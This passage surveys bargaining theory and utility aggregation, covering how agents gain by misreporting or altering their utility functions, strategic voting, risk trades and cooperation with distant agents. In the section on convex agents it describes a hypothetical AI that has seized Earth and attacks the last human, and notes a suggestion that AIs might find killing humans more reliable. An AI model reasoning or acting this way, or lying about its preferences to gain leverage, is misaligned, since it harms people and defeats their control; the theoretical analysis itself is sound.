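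Telling participants that the numbers are utilities might not solve this problem. In *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, Greene and Baron (2001) had people judge distributions of money or life expectancy and also rate how good each individual outcome was. These ratings already reflected diminishing returns, but when the distributions were described by the ratings, people's judgements were just as insensitive to differences at the high end as before. In one experiment, people were also risk averse about utility. Greene and Baron conclude that people overextend a sensible rule of thumb about goods, and that this may explain a classic objection to utilitarian distributions. If they are right, a preference for the product over the sum could come from counting diminishing returns twice.

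The choice of zero matters here too. Moore and colleagues multiply the savings, which treats the current cost as the zero. If every group had already received a saving of $30 and we included it in the totals, the second proposal would have the larger product, 531,991 to 531,441. The study didn't test whether people's choices would change in the same way.

People may also distinguish a good compromise from a moral one. In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe asked participants directly about the morality of two scenarios based on Nash's theory. In one, over 80% judged the outcome the theory recommends to be immoral, and in the other, judging it immoral was the most common answer.

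## Misreporting or changing one's utility function to gain weight

The rules for combining preferences take each agent's utility function as given, but in practice the agents usually have to report it. If the shape of the function affects how much its owner gets, an agent may do better by reporting a different one. Suppose again that an agent with linear utility and an agent with utility √b divide one unit by Nash's solution. The concave agent gets a third if it is honest. If it claims to have linear utility too, the problem becomes symmetric and it gets half, which raises its true utility from 0.58 to 0.71.

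### One good

*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) showed that this lie is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the agent's best report whatever the other agent reports. The result assumes that the agents are dividing a single good and that both must report concave utility functions.

Nash's solution picks the share b at which the ratio of the agent's reported marginal utility to its reported utility, u′/u, equals the same ratio for the opponent. If the reported function is concave and starts at 0, its slope at b is at most its average slope between 0 and b, so u′/u is at most 1/b. A linear report reaches this limit at every share. The opponent's ratio rises with b because the opponent is left with less, so no other concave report can make the two ratios equal at a larger b. A linear report is therefore dominant whatever the agent's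 true utility function, provided the agent wants more of the good. It is also dominant under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, where a more concave report makes an agent look more satisfied with its share.

If both agents report linear utility, each gets half, and the reports contain no information about their attitudes to risk. An even split and a coin flip for the whole unit then look equally good, although an agent with utility √b values the split at 0.71 and the coin flip at 0.5. This does little harm when the agents divide a known amount without a lottery. It does more harm when the amount is uncertain, because an efficient agreement would put most of the risk on the agent who minds it least, and the reports no longer show which agent that is.

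Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, points out that the equal division favours the more risk-averse agent, because an agent whose utility is nearly linear has little room to exaggerate. This may appeal to those who thought it unfair to give the more risk-averse agent only a third.

Gómez also questions the restriction to concave reports. An arbitrator could enforce it, but when two people bargain without one, someone willing to lie has no reason to stop at a linear utility function. In Gómez's model, a coin flip decides who gets everything if the reports are too convex for a sure division to be efficient. No report is then dominant, and there are many equilibria, pairs of reports such that neither agent can gain by changing its own. These equilibria can produce any division that both agents like at least as much as the coin flip, so the agent with utility √b may get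 anywhere from a quarter to a half of the total.

The agent that commits to a report first can choose within that range. Suppose the linear agent reports that three quarters of the unit is worth only half as much to it as the whole. Nash's solution always gives each agent at least half of its highest reported utility, so the best the other agent can do is accept a quarter of the unit or take the coin flip.

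Agents gain from a different lie when the division maximises the sum of normalised utilities. Against an honest opponent with linear utility, an agent can claim that its utility rises evenly until it has 99% of the unit and then stops. Its reported slope is 1/0.99, just above the opponent's slope of 1, so it gets the 99%. The opponent can protect itself by claiming that its own utility rises evenly until it has half the unit and then stops. Its reported slope is then 2 up to a half, and no concave function that runs from 0 to 1 can be steeper than 2 beyond a half. If both agents make this claim, they split the unit evenly. Under Nash's solution, they reach the same split by pretending that their utility is linear.

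Agents can also lie about the disagreement point. If Alice and Bob both have linear utility, and Bob convinces Alice that he would be as happy with no deal as with 0.8 of the unit, Nash's solution gives him 0.9. If Alice makes the same claim about herself, no division satisfies both of them and they get nothing. Crawford and Varian's equal division therefore depends on each side knowing what no deal is worth to the other.

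### Several goods

With several goods, agents can also misreport which goods they prefer. As Kıbrıs (2002) explains in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, no report is then dominant. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, nevertheless found that lying can lead to a sensible outcome. Imagine that two agents start with half of everything and trade at prices that balance supply and demand. Sobel proved that any division they could reach this way, given their true preferences, is also an equilibrium outcome when they lie to an arbitrator who uses Nash's solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or certain others. (Strictly, no agent may plan to buy more of a good than exists.)

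For example, Alice and Bob divide one kilo of apples and one kilo of bananas. Alice would spend two thirds of any budget on apples, and Bob would spend two thirds of his on bananas. If each started with half of each fruit and they then traded, both fruits would have the same price, and Alice would end up with two thirds of the apples and one third of the bananas.

Now suppose that both tell the arbitrator they care only about the total weight of fruit. Since Bob must get at least half of his highest reported utility, he gets at least one kilo, and Alice can't get more than one kilo whatever she reports. Her favourite kilo is the one that trade would have given her. The same is true for Bob, so neither gains by changing their report. But the reports don't show which fruit either of them prefers, so the arbitrator finds all divisions into equal weights tied. Sobel's agents therefore submit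 their utility functions along with a proposal for breaking ties, which contains the information missing from the reports.

Sobel (1998), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, proved a similar result for the sum of normalised utilities with any number of agents. Kıbrıs extended the 1981 result to exchanges between people who already own different goods, and to every bargaining rule that is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than disagreement. If agents settle on these equilibria, it hardly matters which rule the arbitrator uses. But they may not, and Kıbrıs notes that other lies can lead to divisions both agents would like to change.

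### When one side is honest

Stuart Armstrong considered the more worrying case in which only one agent lies. Armstrong's LessWrong post *In the Pareto world liars prosper* gives a short proof that every efficient rule that treats both agents alike sometimes rewards a lie. The table lists five options, with Alice's utility before Bob's.

| Option | True utilities, case 1 | True utilities, case 2 | Reports in both cases |
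|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| B | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| C | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.95, 0.4 |
| D | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| E | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 |

If everyone is honest, symmetry and efficiency lead to C in case 1 and E in case 2. Suppose Bob lies in case 1 by saying that C is worth only 0.4 to him, and Alice lies in case 2 by overstating the value of C and D to her. Both cases now produce the same reports, so the rule must make the same choice in both. The efficient choices are A, B, C, lotteries between A and C, and lotteries between C and B. If the rule picks A or a lottery between A and C, Bob's true utility in case 1 is more than 0.95, so he gains by lying. If it picks anything else, Alice gains by lying, because her true utility in case 2 is at least 0.6 instead of 0.55.

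A commenter pointed out that economists already had theorems of this kind. The best known, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, implies that under any deterministic, non-dictatorial voting rule with three or more possible winners, a voter can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly.

These proofs show that an agent can sometimes gain by lying, but not how much. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that under Nash's solution, an agent who knows everyone's preferences can force the choice of any outcome that both agents prefer to disagreement, including its own favorite among them. It does this by claiming that all the others are worse than disagreement.

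Suppose three plans would give Alice and Bob gains of 2 and 6, 4 and 4, or 6 and 1. Nash's solution picks the second plan. Alice wants the last one, so she claims that each of the other two would leave her 1 unit worse off than disagreement. Nash's solution allows lotteries, so this claim gets her only a 67% chance of the last plan, with a 33% chance of the first. If she claims instead that each of the other two would leave her 25 units worse off, she gets the last plan for certain, and Bob's gain falls from 4 to 1.

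Rules that measure gains against each agent's best attainable outcome take extra steps to manipulate, because lowering the declared utility of other outcomes may also lower the declared maximum. Armstrong's liar keeps the maximum high by claiming to love an option that the other agent hates and the rule will never choose. For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the liar must also make the outcome she wants appear to give both agents the same fraction of their maximum gains. The third plan gives Bob a sixth of the most he could gain, so Alice has to claim that it gives her only a sixth of her own maximum. She could declare a utility of 1 for it and 6 for a fourth plan that would ruin Bob. Under the definition used earlier, the fourth plan wouldn't count toward her maximum, because Bob would never accept it. Alice wouldn't need it in that case, because the worse she claims the first two plans are,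 the closer the outcome comes to the third.

Armstrong's mutual worth rule is vulnerable to the same trick. Because the rule can leave an honest agent worse off than it would be with no agreement, a liar has even more outcomes to choose from.

Armstrong later generalised the argument in *Lying in negotiations: a maximally bad problem*. When an honest agent and a liar agree on a bargaining rule, the liar can get any outcome that the rule would select for the honest agent and some possible partner, by claiming to be that partner.

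Some aggregation rules give agents no reason to lie about their utility functions. If a coin flip decides which agent makes the whole decision, lying can only change the outcome when the liar wins the flip, and the winner does best by choosing their true favourite. Armstrong suspected that all rules that never reward lying are variants of this one. Under such rules, agents lose much of what they could gain from cooperating. For example, two agents who each get utility √b from receiving an amount b would both prefer an even split to the coin flip.

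### What a liar needs

Alice's lie works only because she knows that Bob would accept the last plan. If that plan would leave him 2 units worse off than disagreement, no plan or lottery is acceptable to both sides given her claims, and both get nothing. The same happens if Bob lies too, by claiming that every plan except the first would leave him 25 units worse off. Armstrong concluded that mutual lying of this kind normally leads to disagreement, unless one outcome is better for both agents than all the others. He left open whether small lies could do only small damage, whether lying to a stranger is worthwhile, and whether repeated rounds of lying would eventually stabilize.

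Armstrong suggested several defences, and people already use most of them. They hide their own preferences, investigate the other side's, and punish exposed liars by refusing to trust them again. A shop that sets one price for everybody doesn't ask about its customers' utility functions. Bargaining with many people at once also helps, because a lie that exploits one of them may backfire with another.

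None of this deters the lie that Crawford and Varian described, because claiming linear utility requires no knowledge of the opponent and does no damage when both sides do it. Armstrong's lie is more powerful because the liar can deny wanting things. When two people divide a cake, everyone knows that both want more of it, so Alice can't credibly claim to prefer a smaller slice. The danger is greatest when the options are so complicated that neither side can easily guess how the other ranks them.

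### Exaggeration in voting

When a large group adds up utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, each member can influence the result only if two options are nearly tied. Raising the reported value of Bangkok slightly improves its chance of beating each rival. If p_A and p_C are the chances that Bangkok is in a near-tie with Amsterdam and with Cardiff, each extra bit that Ann gives Bangkok is worth an amount proportional to

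p_A(0.75 − 0) + p_C(0.75 − 1).

Her current report doesn't appear in this expression, so she should raise the report to 1 if the expression is positive and lower it to 0 if it is negative. Her honest 0.75 is therefore never better than both extremes. She gives Bangkok 0 if a near-tie with Cardiff is more than three times as likely as one with Amsterdam, and 1 if it is less than three times as likely.

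If everyone reasons this way, range normalisation turns into approval voting, in which voters mark each option as acceptable or not. The group no longer learns how strongly Ann prefers Cardiff to Bangkok. Exaggeration is riskier in a group of two. If Ann tells Carl that Bangkok is worth 0 to her, Amsterdam and Cardiff tie for the highest total, and a coin flip between them is worth only 0.5 to her.

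Variance normalisation discourages this kind of exaggeration. Pushing every value to an extreme increases the variance, so the rule shrinks the whole ballot. If all pairs of options are equally likely to be nearly tied, the benefit of raising an option's score is proportional to how far its true utility lies above the voter's average. Because normalisation fixes the total of the squared deviations, the voter does best by making the deviations proportional to those benefits, as they are on an honest ballot. Honesty can also be best when some options are more likely to be in contention than others, but only if the rule calculates the variance with the same probabilities the voter uses.

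This is the basis for the claim that variance normalisation is strategy-proof when everyone shares the same beliefs about the outcomes. The voting theorist Jameson Quinn reportedly objected that voters' beliefs differ too much for this to help, and that strategic voting is particularly harmful under rules of this kind. Quinn's full reasoning isn't available, but Ann's holiday may illustrate it. Suppose she thinks only Bangkok and Cardiff can win, while the rule treats all three cities as equally likely. Her best strategy is then to score Cardiff as far above average as she can, Bangkok equally far below, and Amsterdam in the middle, although Amsterdam is her least favourite. If half the voters do this and the other half, who prefer Bangkok, do the reverse, all three cities tie, and one extra voter who likes Amsterdam can send everyone there. Under range normalisation, both camps would give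 Amsterdam 0 if they thought it had even a small chance of winning.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* acknowledges that variance normalisation needs a single set of probabilities, but argues that any coherent way of combining people's preferences has to settle on one. This is a reasonable defence of the rule as an ideal, but it doesn't address strategic voting, because voters will act on their own beliefs about who is likely to win, whatever probabilities the rule adopts.

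Quinn's warning also concerned quadratic voting, in which the cost of votes rises with the square of the number cast, much as squared deviations use up a ballot's variance. *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2020) tested quadratic voting on two samples of Californians, using four initiatives prepared for the 2016 ballot. Some intense minorities won, and by the paper's measure total welfare was higher than under majority voting. But the voters faced separate yes-or-no questions, so they had no reason to bury a strong rival beneath a weak one.

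Quinn also objected that a voting method should be judged by the quality of its results rather than by how well it resists strategy. On that view, range normalisation may be better in practice, because approval voting works fairly well. But measuring the quality of a result usually means adding up voters' utilities, which already requires the group to have a normalisation.

### Becoming someone else

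Even if the agents can reliably detect lies, for example by reading each other's source code, the agent with utility √b can still gain by actually changing its utility function to b before it bargains. Under its current utility function, getting half is better than getting a third, so it has a reason to make the change, and afterwards its report is true. Inspecting the other side's preferences, one of Armstrong's defences, doesn't prevent this. Under range normalisation, agents would have a similar reason to adopt black-and-white preferences.

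Unlike lying about one's preferences, changing them can lead to worse choices later. The modified agent would give up a guaranteed half unit for a 51% chance of the whole unit, which lowers its expected utility from 0.71 to 0.51 by its original standards. The change is therefore worthwhile only if the agent can reverse it, or if the gain from bargaining outweighs the losses from gambles it will take later.

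The concave agent can avoid the problem by appointing a delegate with linear utility, who collects half of the unit while the agent keeps its own preferences. Risk aversion usually weakens a bargainer, so each side should avoid sending a risk-averse delegate, but a risk-seeking one can be just as bad. If the delegate has utility b² and the opponent is linear, the efficient agreement is a coin flip for the whole unit, which is worth only 0.5 to the agent who sent the delegate.

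Altruists have an odd incentive to become egoists, or to send egoists to negotiate for them. In the earlier example of an egoist and an altruist who cares about the average of their happiness, adding their utilities with equal weights counts the egoist's happiness three times as much as the altruist's. If an egoist took the altruist's place, the group would maximise the plain sum of their happiness, which is what the altruist wanted.

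## Trades between agents with diminishing, constant and increasing returns

Differences in curvature affect how agents divide a resource, and they also let agents trade risk, since a cautious agent will pay to avoid a risk that a bolder agent will pay to take on. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* illustrates this with two friends. Amicus gets utility √c from c units of gold, and Vespasian gets c². They are equally likely to both be poor, with 10 gold each, or both be rich, with 40 each. Before they find out which, they agree that Vespasian will give Amicus 5 gold if they are poor, and that Amicus will give Vespasian 5 if they are rich.

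| | Gold if both are poor | Gold if both are rich | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amicus without the pact | 10 | 40 | 4.74 |
| Amicus with the pact | 15 | 35 | 4.89 |
| Vespasian without the pact | 10 | 40 | 850 |
| Vespasian with the pact | 5 | 45 | 1,025 |

Each man gets 25 gold on average with or without the pact. The pact only moves risk from Amicus to Vespasian, which both men prefer.

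They could do better still by exchanging 10 gold instead of 5, which raises their expected utilities to 4.97 and 1,250. Vespasian then has nothing when they are poor, so he can't give any more. They still have a bargaining problem over the repayment, because any amount between about 1.3 and 14.8 gold leaves both men better off than they would be without a pact.

In the story, Vespasian helps Amicus when they are young and Amicus repays him years later, but in the calculation only one of the two cases happens, so whoever has to help gets nothing back. The pact works only if both men keep promises that they would then prefer to break.

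### Betting on the size of the universe

A concave agent and a linear agent can make the same kind of trade, with terms that depend on how many resources exist. Suppose the universe contains either 2 or 200 units, with equal probability, and each agent would own half. The concave agent, with utility √c, has an expected utility of 5.5, and the linear agent has 50.5. They agree that the concave agent will get everything in the small universe and the linear agent will get 105 units in the large one. The concave agent's expected utility rises to 5.58 and the linear agent's rises to 52.5.

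Maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities leads to trades of this form. If √c has weight w and the linear agent's utility has weight 1, the concave agent should receive more until its weighted slope, w/(2√c), falls to 1, which happens at w²/4 units however large the universe is. The concave agent gets everything up to that amount and the linear agent gets the rest. With a weight of about 19.5, the concave agent's limit is 95 units, as in the example. With the same weights, the linear agent gets nothing in the small universe and more than half of the large one.

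In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai concludes from this that a total utilitarian, who values each additional happy life equally, should have been willing to trade influence in a universe like ours for influence in a much bigger one. Nobody made such a deal, but perhaps the utilitarian should act as if they had made one, and leave our comparatively small universe to people with other values. The essay accepts that a total utilitarian may reject this reasoning. They have good reason to, unless they think people with other values would have kept their side of the bargain in a larger universe.

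### Convex agents as trading partners

Vespasian is only mildly convex, but *All About Concave and Convex Agents* also describes an AI whose utility doubles with every unit of resources. It has taken over the whole Earth except for one house, where the last human has a bomb that could destroy the accessible universe. The AI calculates that an attack has one chance in eighty billion of succeeding. It attacks anyway, because the utility of everything it already owns is negligible compared with what the house would add. Threats that would deter a concave or linear agent therefore don't deter this one.

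One commenter replied that we would almost never meet a powerful agent of this kind, because it would already have gambled everything away. For example, suppose an agent can repeatedly stake any part of its wealth on a bet that it has a 60% chance of winning, and that a win pays an amount equal to the stake. Even a linear agent will stake everything each time. After ten rounds, it has about one chance in 165 of having 1,024 times its original wealth, and otherwise it has nothing. The Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, would stake only 20% each time. The linear agent is making no mistake by its own standards, because staking everything multiplies its expected wealth by 6.2 over the ten rounds, while the Kelly rule multiplies it by only 1.5. Some commenters were therefore wrong to think that repeated bets would force any rational agent to follow the Kelly rule.

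The prediction of ruin also assumes that the agent can always find another gamble. Another commenter noted that an agent holding everyone's resources would have nobody left to bet against, and that convex agents might therefore try to maximise their chance of reaching that position.

Other replies suggested ways to trade with convex agents. The human could offer the AI a lottery with slightly better odds than an attack, which the AI should prefer to attacking. If the AI won, it would get the house, and if it lost, it would shut itself down and return the world. The human would need assurance that the AI would shut down after losing. Two exponential agents could agree to toss a coin, weighted by their relative power, with the loser handing over everything. An exponential agent could also bet on the size of the universe by giving a less convex agent its share of small universes in exchange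 for a larger share of big ones.

The bet on size may not have a well-defined value for the exponential agent. If each extra unit of resources doubles the agent's utility but only halves the probability that the universe is that large, the bet's expected utility is infinite, like the expected payout of Bernoulli's coin-tossing game. Linear agents have the same problem if the probability falls slowly enough as size increases.

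Concave agents can also be hard to make deals with because they value certainty. One commenter suspected that some AIs would consider killing all humans more reliable than leaving them alive. The post doesn't settle which shape an AI's utility function is likely to have. Agents usually use their best opportunities first, so returns diminish, but a developer might reward later improvements more strongly to keep a system searching for them.

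### Cooperating with agents we can't contact

Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* considers trades between agents so far apart that they can't affect each other. Suppose two programs with identical code must each decide whether to give up something to help the other. Neither can influence the other, but each can infer that the other will make the same choice, so under some decision theories both should help. In a large enough universe, many distant agents may reason much as we do. If we put some of our resources into their goals, that is evidence that they will put some of theirs into ours.

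The model has many agents, each in its own universe. An agent's type consists of its values and its circumstances, and agents of the same type act alike. Agents of each type have beliefs about how common the types are in other universes. Treutlein also assumes that an agent's utility is the sum of every agent's contribution to it. This assumption fits a total utilitarian but not someone who cares about average well-being across all universes.

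With two types, let q be an agent's belief that any other agent has the other type. Because there are so many agents, what an agent produces for itself in its own universe hardly matters. Its expected utility is approximately proportional to

(1 − q) × (what its own type produces for it) + q × (what the other type produces for it).

A compromise benefits the agent if the second term rises by more than the first term falls. Treutlein selects the compromise with Nash's bargaining solution, where the disagreement point is the outcome in which every agent pursues only its own values. Normalising by variance instead could leave some agents worse off than without a compromise.

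Suppose the two types are equally common and each believes q about the other. Treutlein's formulas give these increases in expected utility:

| Belief in the other type | Square-root utility | Logarithmic, 100 units per universe | Logarithmic, a billion units per universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/8 | 1% | 5% | 12% |

With square-root utility, the gains fall roughly with the square of q. Stuart Armstrong had earlier called this a "double decrease", because a lower q makes each contribution from the other type less valuable in expectation and also makes both types contribute less. When q is 1/4, each agent spends 10% of its resources on the other type's values. With logarithmic utility it spends 25%, because the first few units spent on any goal are worth much more than later ones.

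These percentages depend on where utility is zero, which the model sets at no resources for square roots and at one unit for logarithms. We can avoid this dependence by calculating how much more an agent would need in each universe of its own type to do as well without a compromise. When q is 1/4, it would need 11% more with square roots, 2.2 times as much with logarithms and 100 units, and about 470 times as much with logarithms and a billion units. The gains from logarithmic utility are therefore larger than they appear in the table. But if q is below 1% and each universe has only 100 units, the share for the other type's values would be less than one unit, so the agents don't trade.

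The gains from trade depend on what agents believe about each other, and they can be substantial even when one type is rare. Treutlein considers two types with square-root utilities who agree that three quarters of all agents belong to the first type. Without a compromise, their expected utilities are 0.75 and 0.25. A compromise raises these to about 0.92 and 0.39, an increase of about 23% for the common type and 56% for the rarer one. The gains shrink when agents of each type suspect that most other agents resemble themselves.

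The model assumes that all the agents' beliefs come from a common prior and that agents expect each other to use the same bargaining solution. Treutlein found cases in which a subgroup could do better by leaving the general compromise, so agents would first have to work out whom to cooperate with.

If returns to resources are linear instead, the gains in this model disappear whenever q is below 1/2, because a unit spent on an agent's own values is then always worth more to it than a matching unit from the other type. *Universes can specialize* points out that linear agents can still trade if their universes are good at producing different things. Suppose widget lovers live in universes where a unit of resources makes 1 widget or 10 diamonds, and diamond lovers live where it makes 10 widgets or 1 diamond. If each type produces what the other wants, a widget lover loses 1 widget with probability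 1 − q and gains 10 with probability q, so the exchange is worthwhile if q is above 1/11. The essay adds that instead of literally trading, the agents might all maximise one compromise utility function.

### Should utility be linear in what finally matters?

Some forum commenters argue that almost everyone should be linear about whatever they ultimately value, such as happy lives, even if they aren't linear about money. Suppose the total value of happy lives is a smooth function of their number, with diminishing returns. If we live in a vast multiverse, that number is enormous and we can change it only slightly. Over such a small change, any smooth curve is almost a straight line. For example, if the value is the square root of the number of lives and 10²⁰ already exist, ten billion more raise the value by 0.5 and twenty billion more raise it by 1, both to nine decimal places.

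This doesn't imply linear returns to resources. We might still use up the best ways of creating happy lives in our own universe, and the square-root and logarithmic cases in Treutlein's model only require returns to diminish separately in each universe.

Someone could escape the conclusion by caring about the number of happy lives in each universe rather than the total across universes. Defenders of the argument find this as odd as caring about happy lives per acre. It seems less odd if we value variety and think near-duplication matters more when the lives are close together, though people disagree about whether distance should matter.

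A more serious objection is that our decisions may be correlated with those of many similar agents. If they all do what we do, the total can change a lot, and the curvature of the utility function matters again. Defenders reply that the correlation is too weak to have this effect across such a large multiverse. That may be right, but evidential cooperation relies on the same correlation, so anyone who expects large gains from cooperating with distant agents can't also assume that their choices barely affect the total.

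The argument also applies only to gambles whose outcomes vary from place to place. If a quantum coin decides how many people we save, the total elsewhere stays the same. But if we bet on a fact that holds everywhere, such as whether physics allows enormous civilisations, the total depends on the answer. We should then use the whole utility curve, not the slope at one point. An agent could therefore be linear about almost every local decision and still want to insure against a small universe.

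Other people reject linearity because of what it implies for large gambles. Suppose an agent can choose between a civilisation of 10¹⁰⁰ happy people and a gamble with a 10% chance of 10¹⁰² happy people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. A linear agent takes the gamble because its expected population is ten times larger, but most people would probably think that reckless. Adding a fixed penalty for extinction doesn't solve the problem, because the agent would still gamble if both populations were scaled up enough.

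The example is less persuasive if many civilisations elsewhere face the same gamble independently. About a tenth of them would succeed, so if they all took the gamble, the total population would become roughly ten times as large, with very little risk. The intuition against the gamble may come from picturing our civilisation as the only one.

A more general problem is that an agent with unbounded utility would give up something valuable for an arbitrarily small chance of a prize, provided the prize is large enough. Most people would refuse to pay a stranger who claimed, without evidence, to control the fate of an astronomical number of lives. Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, also implies that utility is bounded, while the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. A bounded utility function can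 be nearly linear over a wide range of outcomes, but not over an unlimited range.

*The Saturation View* (MacAskill 2026) presents an alternative to total utilitarianism that MacAskill developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. MacAskill objects that total utilitarianism implies we should give up a billion galaxies of bliss for a gamble that would almost certainly bring vast suffering, as long as it also had a tiny chance of a good enough outcome. It also implies, he argues, that the best use of a fixed stock of resources may be to copy a few kinds of being over and over. On the saturation view, variety is valuable in itself, so each new life adds less value if many similar lives already exist.

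Commenters replied that a victim's torture is no less terrible because someone far away has suffered in the same way. On this view, however, it may make the world hardly any worse. The value of our actions would also depend on whether distant aliens have similar experiences, which we can't discover. MacAskill accepts that very bad worlds are difficult for the view. Another commenter thought the appeal of variety came from double counting, because a person's well-being already reflects any boredom they feel. Greene and Baron's participants may have made a similar mistake.

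If all the agents in a shared plan have linear utility, a weighted sum gives no reason to divide the resources, unless the agents want different kinds of them. If some agents' values saturate, those agents should get priority until they reach saturation, and the linear agents should get the rest. But if distant civilisations have already created most kinds of good life, a further galaxy adds very little on the saturation view, and an unnormalised sum would give that view almost no influence here. Mutual worth normalisation would restore its influence, because it scales each agent's utilities by what that agent can still gain.

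### Linear values and quickly satisfied ones

Compromise is easiest when one side needs few resources to get most of what it wants. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) describes a case in which most people want a recognisable utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. If the majority gets the Milky Way and the utilitarians get all the other galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want.

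The aggregation rules give nearly the same division when a small share of resources satisfies one agent, although they gave very different divisions for moderately concave agents. Suppose one agent's utility rises linearly until it has 1% of the galaxies and then stops, while the other's is linear throughout, and both get nothing without an agreement. The sum of normalised utilities and Nash's solution both give the first agent exactly 1%, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 0.99%. The first agent's large marginal weight takes very little from the linear agent, because a small share satisfies the first agent almost completely.

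Two linear views usually have less to gain from each other. If each would otherwise control half of all resources, it would already get half of its maximum utility, so trade could at most double its utility. Both could come close to that only if they want different resources, or if some use of resources is nearly ideal for both. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely if each view has very specific aims. For example, two people who want to worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

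The same person can be easy or hard to satisfy depending on their wealth. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers people whose utility is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is spending on basic goods, y is spending on projects that only they value, such as simulations of themselves, and g is everyone's total spending on something they all value. Suppose ten billion people have $10,000 each. Acting alone, each spends $400 on basic goods, at which point another dollar is worth 0.025 wherever it goes. The other $9,600 goes to private projects and nothing goes to the shared good.

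If they can make a binding agreement, everyone else matches each dollar a person contributes. Together, those dollars buy $10 billion of the shared good, which is worth 0.05 to each person, twice as much as a dollar spent on a private project. Each person spends $100 on basic goods and $9,900 on the shared good, and their utility rises from 260 to 505. With fewer than five billion people, the agreement wouldn't be worthwhile. Linear agents can therefore gain much more from trade when they value something in common, even slightly, and the gains grow with the number of participants.

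Each person would still prefer to let the others pay, so Forethought suggests funding shared goods through taxes. Evidential cooperation would remove this temptation, since an agent who keeps its money has evidence that similar agents will keep theirs. The result also depends on the assumed utility function. Some people might spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on each kind of good, whatever its price, so making the shared good cheaper wouldn't lead them to spend more on it.

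People with utilities like these might accept a settlement today that gives them mainly basic goods, because they value those so highly at first. Once they are rich, extra resources go to the linear part of their utility, and a compromise has to offer far more to satisfy them. Forethought notes that Nash bargaining could therefore lead to very different results now and later. Threats could also destroy much of the value of a compromise, for example if one side demanded more resources and threatened, if refused, to create what another side most wants to prevent.
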